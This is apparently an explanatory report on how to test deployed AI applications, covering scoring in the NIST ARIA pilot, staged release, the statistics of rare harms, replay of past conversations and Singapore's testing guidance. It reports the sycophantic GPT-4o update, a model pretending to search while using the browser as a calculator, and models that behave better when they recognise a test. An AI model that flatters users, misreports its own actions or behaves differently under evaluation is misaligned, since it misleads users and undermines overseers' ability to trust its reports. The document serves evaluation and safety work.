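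Greenberg and colleagues also say that Application C's high scores came from small samples. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that the script was short because NIST assumed developers had already tested their models thoroughly, and wanted only to confirm that each application worked as claimed. A short script is reasonable for that purpose, but the check then counted as much as the other two tests in the tree. An application that fails one prompt in five would still pass three independent prompts in a row about half the time, and eight in a row about 17% of the time. Two unlucky replies can also give an application a very low score.

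Taking the maximum makes this worse, because random error pushes the highest of several scores upwards on average:

$$E[\max(X_1,X_2,X_3)] \ge \max(E[X_1],E[X_2],E[X_3])$$

Suppose an application's true score is 3 on all three tests, and each measurement has independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three measurements will average about 3.85. If one test is much noisier than the others, it will supply the highest score more often than either of them, even though the true scores are equal. The pilot's scores don't include margins of error because NIST is still working on how to calculate them.

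Averaging the three scores can hide a serious failure. If a red team can reliably extract customers' addresses but the other two tests find no problems, scores of 10, 0 and 0 average to 3.3, which looks reassuring.

Whether to average the scores or take the maximum depends on what they measure. An average reduces noise when the scores are repeated measurements of one thing, such as ten annotators' opinions of one reply. The maximum makes more sense when each score describes a different way of causing harm and any one of them would be reason enough to stop, provided that each test is large enough to trust. The shop could average the marks for clarity, take the worst result for privacy, and keep the two separate.

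### Comparing applications without a single score

A buyer might still want to know which of two refund assistants is better. Greenberg and colleagues define a cautious way to compare trees that have the same branches and the same rules. Let $f_k(M)$ be the score of tree $M$ at point $k$. Then

$$M_1 \le M_2 \iff f_k(M_1) \le f_k(M_2)\ \text{for every } k$$

Higher scores mean more risk, so the first assistant counts as no riskier than the second only if its score is equal or lower at every point in the tree. If it scores lower with attackers but higher with ordinary customers, neither assistant counts as safer overall.

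Mathematicians call this a partial ordering. It often won't produce a winner, especially in a tree with dozens of points, where chance alone will usually put each assistant ahead on at least one. But the buyer can then usefully ask whether fraud or confused customers is the bigger problem for this shop. With a single score, the answer is built into the formula, even if nobody intended it. Until the trees include uncertainty, Greenberg and colleagues consider them better suited to describing one application than to comparing several.

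NIST has since turned the pilot into more general guidance. It lists a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, dated 18 September 2026. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) lets an organisation assemble its own set of "events", each of which produces data on something the organisation wants to measure.

A buyer still has to decide whether an application that scored 4.29 in the ARIA pilot is good enough to launch. Schwartz and colleagues state in ARIA's design document that NIST doesn't set thresholds for others to use, and the programme is not a certification scheme.

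### Tests in sequence

A staged design makes that decision part of the procedure. The tests run from cheap to expensive and from harmless to risky, and the system must meet a condition at each stage before moving to the next. NORC's *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026) describes a small example. Five staff at NORC, a research organisation, attacked a health assistant for carers of older relatives before any study participants used it.

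The shop might write down something like this:

| Stage | Condition for going on | If the assistant fails |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | At least 95% of decisions correct on the queries kept for the final test | Change the instructions and test again on fresh queries |
| Red team | No address leaks, and no successful trick still works after repairs | Repair the fault, then repeat the attacks along with honest claims |
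| Release to 2% of customers | Staff overturn no more than one refusal in 50 over four weeks | Go back to the old service |
| Full release with monitoring | Wrongful refusals in the weekly sample stay under the same limit | Restrict the assistant or switch it off |

The numbers are only examples, but the shop should choose them before it sees the results, because once a launch date is set, a score of 93% can start to seem close enough to 95%.

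Running the tests in sequence, unlike in the ARIA pilot, spares people from using a system that has already failed a cheaper test. The Toronto kidney model shows the benefit, since its silent trial exposed the fault before any doctor acted on the model's advice. The drawback is that if the assistant fails the benchmark and never reaches customers, the shop won't find out whether it would have done well with them, as Application C did. A benchmark that doesn't resemble real use closely can therefore keep out a good product. It makes sense to investigate a surprising failure before rejecting the system, and perhaps to run a few supervised sessions alongside the early tests.

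Requiring a pass at every stage is like taking the maximum risk score, because one bad result determines the overall result. Extra stages also catch more faults, but only if they don't all miss the same ones. If each of three tests independently misses 30% of serious faults, all three together miss 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If none of them measures a particular fault, a fourth test of the same sort won't find it either.

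### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had a blind spot of this kind with GPT-4o, then the model behind much of ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company used at the time. "Offline" evaluations, benchmarks run without users, covered mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff talked to each new model in what the company called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users, but also covered answers about high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Red teams tested the most advanced models and risky new product features. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number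 of users in an A/B test, a live comparison with the existing version. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which replies they preferred side by side, and how they used the product.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could stop a launch, but the company used its tests for problems such as deception and hallucination (making things up) more to track overall progress than to decide whether to launch. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance on chatbots.

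The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It watched how people used the model for the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April it realized something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

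### How good test results misled OpenAI

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward during training, so the model learned to produce replies that people rated highly. OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

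This also makes the A/B test weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on people's approval and then tested it partly by whether people approved. A flattering model would do well in both training and testing. The favourable user ratings were therefore close to a repeat of the training signal, and should have added little confidence that the model's advice was sound.

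The test also measured people's immediate reactions, but much of the harm from flattery comes later. Someone may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees they should resign immediately, then regret resigning a month later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

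In ARIA's terms, OpenAI had user perceptions but few annotations to compare them with. A trained reader who checked a sample of the conversations against a written definition of sycophancy might have noticed the sycophancy that users enjoyed. ARIA's formula would have weakened this warning, though, because it averages the two groups' scores. If users gave a flattering chatbot a risk score of 1 and annotators gave it 7, its field-testing score would be 4. It would be more useful to report that the two groups disagreed so much and find out why.

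### What a tester's doubt should count for

With hindsight the testers were right, but a company can't cancel every launch because somebody finds the tone odd. Suppose that $p$ is the probability that a tester's doubt points to a serious fault, $H$ is the harm from launching with that fault, and $D$ is the cost of a delay long enough to settle the question. Delay is worthwhile when

$$pH > D$$

Delaying a change to a chatbot's personality by a week does fairly little harm, while a fault could affect everybody who uses the product. If the fault would do 50 times as much harm as the delay, waiting is worthwhile when the chance that the testers are right is above 2%. This is true even for someone who trusts the A/B test more than the testers, provided the delay can help show whether the testers are right. In this case it could have, because OpenAI could have asked the testers what felt wrong,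 written prompts to bring it out, and compared the old and new versions.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and announced several changes. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was rough measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. Someone would have to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. The company also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Some releases would have an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try the model and give feedback before launch.

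Treating behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch seems the most important of these changes, because the old process had already produced a warning but had no rule for acting on it. The alpha phase may help less. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which a thumbs-down doesn't show, but people who sign up to test a chatbot may be less likely than others to rely on it in a crisis. OpenAI said it had been slow to recognise how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

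All of this comes from the company's own account, which omits the A/B test figures and the number of testers who objected, so outsiders can't use it to judge how strong the evidence was on either side. The company is still unusually frank about which checks could block a launch. Developers could usefully state this for every release.

### Turning failures into test items

The new sycophancy tests are an example of turning a failure found in use into a first-stage test. The shop can do the same with customers' messages and the tricks its red team finds. If the assistant wrongly refuses a customer who wrote "they fell apart" instead of "faulty", the shop can remove her name and address from the message and add it to the benchmark. It can also add a few variations, because otherwise the developers may fix only that phrase and the assistant may still fail on "the sole came off".

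Old failures should be scored separately from the ordinary queries, however. Suppose the shop adds 200 of them to its original 500 queries. An updated assistant gets 91% of the originals right, the same as the previous version, and 60% of the old failures, all of which the previous version got wrong. Its combined score is 575 out of 700, or 82%. The assistant has improved, but the reported score has dropped by nine points because the added questions are harder.

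The shop therefore needs two collections of test messages. The first holds messages the assistant has failed on before, and every update should get nearly all of them right. The second is a fresh random sample of recent customer messages, used to estimate how well the assistant will do with next month's customers. Developers will eventually tune the assistant on the first collection, so a perfect score there shows only that known faults haven't come back.

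## How many tests are enough: rarity, severity and scale of use

If the assistant answers a fresh random sample of 500 customer messages without revealing another customer's address, the shop can't conclude that it never will. An assistant that leaks an address in one conversation in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of getting through 500 conversations without a leak.

### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the harm rate, here the share of conversations in which the assistant leaks an address. If the conversations are independent, the probability of no leak in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

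$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds when $p$ is small. For 500 conversations without a leak, the upper limit on the leak rate is 0.6%, or about one in 167 conversations.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and doctors have used it for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with 60 such operations and no deaths could still have a death rate of 5%.

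Specialists in drug safety also apply the rule to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 60 of the shop's 500 messages came from customers writing in a second language, the limit for those customers is 5%, not 0.6%.

The rule assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a trial reports none. If the shop's checking program catches only half of all leaks, the upper limit doubles to 1.2%.

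### One in a million, ten times a day

Even a rare harm can happen every day in a popular product. The table shows how many trials are needed for a 95% chance of seeing a harm at least once, and how often that harm would happen in a small service and a very large one.

| Harm rate | Trials needed | At 10,000 conversations a day | At 10 million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100 a day | 100,000 a day |
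| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 a day | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 every 100 days | 10 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 every 2.7 years | 1 a day |

A developer with ten million conversations a day would need three million trials before release to be reasonably sure of seeing a harm that will happen ten times a day. To be 95% confident that a harm will happen less than once a day on average, a developer needs to test about three days' worth of conversations without seeing it. That is 30,000 conversations for a service with 10,000 a day, and 30 million for one with ten million a day.

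If a model leaks an address as rarely as it gives an undeserved refund, the shop needs as many trials to see one failure as the other. Severity therefore has to affect the number of tests through the failure rate the shop is willing to accept and how sure it wants to be that the true rate is no higher.

### How far a clean result should change the odds

The rule of three gives a limit but not the probability that a system is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, approaches that question by comparing two hypotheses. Under the first, the system carries elevated risk and has harm rate $p_1$. Under the second, its risk is acceptable and it has the lower rate $p_0$. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of that result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

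$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the odds of elevated risk before the test by $\Lambda$ gives the odds after it. To reduce the odds to a fraction $\tau$ of what they were, the test needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_1)/(1-p_0)\right]}$$

Suppose that 1% is an elevated rate of harmful replies and 0.5% is an acceptable one. Each harmless reply multiplies the odds that the model's rate is elevated by about 0.995, so 138 harmless replies in a row halve the odds and 458 cut them to a tenth. Someone who started with even odds would then put the probability of an elevated rate at about 9%. If both rates are ten times lower, the test needs about ten times as many prompts, with 1,386 to halve the odds and 4,602 to cut them to a tenth.

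Kaur uses severity to set $\tau$. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator should then want testing to cut those odds a hundredfold, which takes 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Safety benchmarks usually have far fewer than 92,097 prompts. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, and the widely used AdvBench has 520.

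If the shop insists on a perfect score, however, it will reject about nine out of ten acceptable systems, because a system with the acceptable failure rate of 0.5% has only about a 10% chance of getting through 458 prompts without a failure. It would do better to run a larger test and decide in advance how many failures to allow. For example, a system with elevated risk would fail about five times in 520 prompts on average, so seeing only one failure would cut the odds of elevated risk about sevenfold. The shop should still repair that failure.

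Comparing two systems takes even more prompts. If one system's harm rate is 1% and the other's is 0.5%, evaluators need about 3,700 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint that uses standard statistics. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and traces the central result to a 1983 medical paper. Anyone can check the sample sizes with a calculator, but they are based on assumed harm rates, because developers publish few measured ones. Kaur also treats 100,000 prompts as the most that is feasible. With that many prompts, a benchmark that finds no harmful responses can't halve the odds that the model has the elevated harm rate if that rate is below about one in 72,000. For such rare harms, Kaur wants evaluators to stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The reasoning is sound, but the ceiling depends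 on the developer's budget, and OpenAI has since analysed more than a million conversations.

### When a failed attack is evidence

A red team might spend a week trying to extract an address from an assistant and fail. This is evidence of safety only if the same team would probably have succeeded against an unsafe assistant.

Let $q_1$ be the probability that the team's procedure succeeds against an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. ("Safe" here means acceptable risk, so a strong enough attack may still work, and a careless judge may record a success that never happened.) The likelihood ratio after $n$ failed campaigns is the same formula with these probabilities in it, $[(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)]^n$. These examples use invented probabilities:

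| Procedure | Against unsafe systems | Against safe systems | Effect of one failed campaign on the odds of elevated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and selective | 90% | 10% | Cuts them ninefold |
| Breaks nearly everything | 90% | 85% | Cuts them by a third |
| Breaks everything equally often | 90% | 90% | None |
| Unskilled | 2% | 1% | Cuts them by about 1% |

If the elevated failure rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, one failed attempt by the skilled team to break a system is about as strong evidence that its rate is acceptable as 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure. The third procedure's attack success rate of 90% would look impressive in a report, but the procedure is equally likely to fail against either kind of system, so its result doesn't help tell them apart.

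To estimate $q_1$, evaluators need a system they know is unsafe. The shop could keep an early version of the assistant that leaked addresses and have the team attack it without telling them which version it is. If the team can't break that one either, its failure to break the new version is weak evidence that the new version is safe. Estimating $q_0$ is harder, because nobody can be certain that a comparison system is safe. If a model recognises a test and behaves better during it, the team's failure is also less informative than the calculation suggests.

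Each trial in this formula is a whole campaign, because 100 messages aren't independent trials if the tester chooses each one based on the last reply. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting each message as a trial. To get a second trial, the shop has to start again with a different tester who doesn't know what the first one tried.

### Trials that are not independent

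Benchmarks have a milder version of the same problem. If somebody writes 20 queries and rewords each of them 25 times, an assistant that handles one version correctly will probably handle most of the others. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of items in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. With 500 queries in groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 147. The shop's upper limit after a clean run is then roughly 2% instead of 0.6%. The formula is an approximation, and a full analysis would model the groups directly.

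Repeating a query can reveal behavior that a single attempt misses, but it doesn't replace testing new queries. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt on a small Llama model under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how much the replies vary. A single reply matched the majority verdict on its prompt 92.5% of the time, compared with about 95% for the majority of three replies.

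Twenty repeats are far too few to test for rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 openly harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. Rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

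Published results often leave out what a reader needs to make these corrections. Kaur discusses the report on Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, which says that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged harmful. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found an Anthropic result that counted tasks, each attempted 30 times, and a Gemini report in which the number of attempts varied from 5 to 30. It also points out that a 0% reported without the number of trials may not mean zero failures, because the figure may have been rounded.

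Attackers break the assumption that conversations are independent of one another. A strange sentence that makes the assistant reveal an address might turn up by accident once in ten million conversations, but once somebody posts it online, thousands of people may paste it in on the same afternoon. No sample of past conversations could have put a limit on that day's harm rate.

Ordinary users' messages can also differ from the test set. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, using two measures of text similarity. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the benchmark prompts are bad imitations of attacks. But we can't use a clean score on one kind of message to limit our estimate of the harm rate for another kind unless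 we have reason to think the two rates are related.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test that finds no failures can still help predict them if evaluators measure how likely each query was to cause one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these measurements to forecast failures in a much larger number of queries. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that both got harmless replies in the test might have elicitation probabilities of one in a billion and one in 10,000.

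As the number of queries grows, the riskiest one among them tends to get riskier. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues transform it into a score that, according to the statistics of extreme values, should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of $n$:

$$-\ln\left(-\ln Q(n)\right) \approx c + d\ln n$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

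For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast for the riskiest query in 100,000 is $10^{-1.78}$, or about one in 60. Sending that query a few dozen times would probably cause a failure, although no query in the test had come near that probability.

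Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, so the researchers could forecast from a few hundred and check the result against the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That share was 72% across all the combinations of test size, deployment size and model. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

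A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a harm will happen daily or once a decade, but not whether it will happen ten or thirty times a day. Most of the forecasts were also of the probability of one specific harmful text or keyword, which takes little computation to calculate but isn't the same as the probability of a useful answer. A smaller experiment that sampled whole replies also gave accurate forecasts.

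The largest deployment in the study was at most a thousand times the size of the test, and the queries in both came from the same source. The simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's replies. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that the forecast can go wrong when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. For example, if none of the shop's test messages contains a forwarded email, the shop can't use the riskiest test messages to predict what a forwarded email might do.

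Measuring a tiny probability by repetition takes many samples, and Angell and colleagues have reduced the number needed with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect harmful replies from that version, and weight each reply by how probable it is in the original model. If a reply is 1,000 times as likely in the unsafe version, it counts as a thousandth of a reply. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of containing one such reply. The method needs access to the model's internals, so the shop couldn't use it on a model it rents from a developer. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* adds that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

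### Replaying real conversations before release

A developer with an earlier product already has a large sample of what people type. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays users' past conversations using an unreleased model. This is similar to running the new model in shadow mode, except that the conversations have already finished.

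To forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release, OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying information and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and a second model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast. After release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

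In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), replay correctly predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the rate changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13 (54%). Replay's median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

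Replay did less well when Williams and colleagues compared it, for GPT-5.4, with simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better overall, partly because many of the rates had barely changed. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

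Replay also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is in a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but almost 100% of conventional test items.

OpenAI studied its own products here. The team fixed its final GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but after the model's release. Outsiders can't repeat the study on the same private conversations, though they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data.

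Even replay on this scale can't reliably find the rarest harms. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million. After GPT-5.4's release, an automated search of about 700,000 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculate that it would have found any new kind with a rate above about 0.003%. This limit is higher than the 0.0004% given by the rule of three because they assumed that the search would need ten cases to detect a problem, rather than one, and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once.

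### Which harms each method can reach

A benchmark of a few thousand varied items can give a useful upper limit on the rate of harms that happen at least once in several hundred uses, provided that the items resemble those uses. For the shop, these harms include wrongful refusals and most misread policies. Replay can measure much rarer harms if a company has enough past conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and the shop, with perhaps a few thousand old conversations, couldn't measure anything nearly that rare.

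Finding severe harms that occur less often than those rates requires a targeted search by red teams or programs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that such a search can find extreme failures without showing how probable they are in ordinary use. If the search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how well the same red team or program has done at finding failures in systems known to be unsafe.

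Some harms will get past all of these tests because they are too rare, depend on a trick nobody has invented yet or come from a use nobody expected. Monitoring can find them, but only after they have begun. Suppose a product that would have ten million conversations a day at full release first opens to 2% of its users. In 15 days it will collect three million conversations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in a million conversations at least once. By then the harm will have occurred three times on average, which may be acceptable if it is an insulting reply, but not if it is help with a weapon.

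Where even a few cases would be too many, the developer has to limit what the system can do or who can use it. A £40 cap on automatic refunds limits the cost of each mistake, and a limit on attempts per account slows down someone trying hundreds of stories. A refund assistant with no access to other customers' addresses can't leak them, so the shop doesn't need three million conversations to rule that out.

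## Fitting the tests to the setting of use

If the shop removes the refund assistant's access to customers' addresses, the setting of use changes and the shop can drop some of its privacy tests. It would need to add tests for fraud if it let the assistant pay larger refunds. The model stays the same in both cases, so the shop can't work out a test plan from the model alone.

Six features of the setting matter most: how severe and how permanent a mistake could be, how vulnerable the users are, who might attack the system, whether a person checks its output, what it has the power to do, and what the law requires. Most of them appear in IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. (LLM stands for large language model.)

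### What each feature adds to the plan

If a shop's AI assistant wrongly refuses a refund, the shop can apologise and pay the next day. An early limited release is attractive when mistakes are this easy to fix, because the shop can learn from real customers. If a mistake could kill somebody, more of the testing has to happen before release. Testers need a larger benchmark of dangerous cases and a red team to search for rare ones, and the field test should start in shadow mode.

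Models used by vulnerable people need more field testing. IMDA's examples of such people are minors, elderly people, people with disabilities and people who are emotionally vulnerable. Some of them may not spot a bad answer, or may act on one that other people would ignore, and a benchmark can't measure either. The benchmark should still include enough messages typical of each group to score the model separately for that group.

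How much red teaming a system needs depends on what an attacker could gain. A chatbot that can pay out money will attract fraudsters, while one that gives a museum's opening hours will mostly attract people trying to get a funny reply to share. Staff can be attackers too, so a system that only employees can use may still need red teaming.

When people check a system's outputs, they should be tested in the field too. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake in 2% of cases and a member of staff reads every output. If staff catch nine mistakes in ten, mistakes get through in 0.2% of cases. If they are rushed and catch only four in ten, the figure is 1.2%, six times as high, even though the model and its benchmark score are the same. IMDA warns that reviewers who face a high volume of outputs get tired or start to trust the machine too readily, so the test should run at their normal workload.

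A system connected to other systems can do more damage when an attack succeeds, so it needs more red teaming, carried out on an isolated copy of the systems it can reach. Legal duties mostly add benchmark items, at least one for each rule, and may set the passing score.

A setting can rank high on one of these features and low on another. A hospital tool that only nurses can use may need less red teaming than a shop's public chatbot but far more field testing.

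### Singapore's procedure

IMDA's procedure has three steps: identify the risks and set passing marks, run the tests, and analyse the results. It covers text applications and concentrates on testing before release. In July 2026 Singapore's AI Safety Institute published an adapted version, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, which also covers systems that use tools.

IMDA starts from five common risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to prompts designed to override the safeguards. An organisation can narrow down an official list by rating every risk on it, which is easier to defend to a regulator, or it can ask what risks its own staff and customers face, which is quicker. CREX, a start-up whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from their bills, used a short version of this exercise. It ranked inaccurate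 figures first and also identified a risk that a general list might miss, which is that an attacker could prompt the system to report zero emissions.

The kit's example is a chatbot that summarises medical histories and gives triage advice to hospital staff. IMDA rates inaccuracy and bias as concerns, and suggests that leaks and attacks could matter less because only staff use the chatbot. That seems too relaxed for medical data, since an employee might look up a neighbour's records. IMDA does, though, advise a small test even for risks an organisation has ranked low.

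Testers next have to decide how much to test. IMDA distinguishes breadth, meaning the range of topics and kinds of user, from depth, meaning repeated runs and subtle variations within a topic. It suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Tests of that size will find common faults, but a model that passes all 50 prompts could still have a failure rate of 6%, and one that passes all 200 could have a rate of 1.5%.

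Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. A footnote in the kit wrongly gives the number as roughly 10,000, which would provide only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure.

### A copy of the real thing

Singapore AISI wants evaluators to access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and safeguards. The test should also reproduce any memory the system keeps. For the refund assistant, that could mean simulating a customer who was refused yesterday and comes back today with a new story. The test must not touch live systems, so the shop needs a copy of its order database filled with invented customers. The copy has to return the same errors and delays as the original. Small differences from real use matter, as OpenAI found when it replayed old conversations.

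The test messages should resemble real ones in purpose, coverage and style. Singapore AISI recommends mapping the categories and variations first, then choosing some cases from each. The shop might list six reasons for a return, four kinds of customer and three ways of writing, ranging from a tidy paragraph to a series of half-sentences. That gives 72 combinations, so writing five messages for each would produce 360 test messages.

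An even spread like this is good for finding weak spots but gives a misleading average, because customers don't arrive in equal numbers from every category. If $w_c$ is the share of real messages in category $c$ and $p_c$ is the failure rate there, the failure rate in use is

$$\sum_c w_c\,p_c$$

Suppose the assistant fails on 2% of ordinary claims and 20% of claims about lost parcels. A test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 11%. If lost parcels make up only 5% of real claims, the failure rate in use is 0.95 × 2% plus 0.05 × 20%, or 2.9%. The shop should report 2.9% as the overall failure rate and work on reducing the failures on lost-parcel claims.

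Few organisations have enough suitable messages to test with. The usual remedy is to have a language model write variations on a small set of good examples. Singapore AISI wants experts to check the variations and evaluators to compare them with real logs, because otherwise they may all be neater than the messages customers write.

The set should also include questions the system should decline. IMDA gives the example of a retail chatbot that should explain the refund policy for a television but not discuss whether parents are responsible for their children's crimes.

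### Where to put the passing mark

IMDA says there is no universal passing mark. One of the two kinds it recommends is a hard gate, for failures that an organisation won't accept however rare they are, such as illegal content. If a benchmark reveals such a failure, the developers must fix it and test again until none remain. IMDA acknowledges that the system may still fail in cases the benchmark doesn't contain.

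For everything else, the organisation can compare the system with people doing the same job, similar products, the underlying model or its own previous version. If the shop's telephone staff wrongly refuse 3% of valid claims, the shop can reasonably require the assistant to do no worse. Comparing each version only with the previous one is riskier, because ten updates could each lower the score by half a percentage point, too little for a small test to detect, and together lower it by five points. The shop should therefore also compare each update with the first version it approved.

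Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, considers both the overall score and individual serious failures. Its default threshold is 95% safe responses, so an agency that ran all 1,600 prompts could get 80 unsafe responses and still meet it. The threshold is below 100% because most users of a government chatbot mean no harm and no system can resist every inventive attack. But a single failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialised advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

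IMDA wants organisations to set thresholds before testing but lets them revise the thresholds afterwards with a proper justification, such as having added a safeguard further along. This exception makes sense, but someone outside the team that wants to launch should approve any reduction.

### Asking the people who will live with the system

The Singapore procedure works best when the risks are already known. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a way to identify them. Evaluators interview the people who will use the system, manage it or be affected by it, and read the organisation's policies and logs. They then turn each concern into a construct with observable signs and record everything in a "context brief". They also note in the brief which signs they can measure on a computer and which they can see only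 in the workplace.

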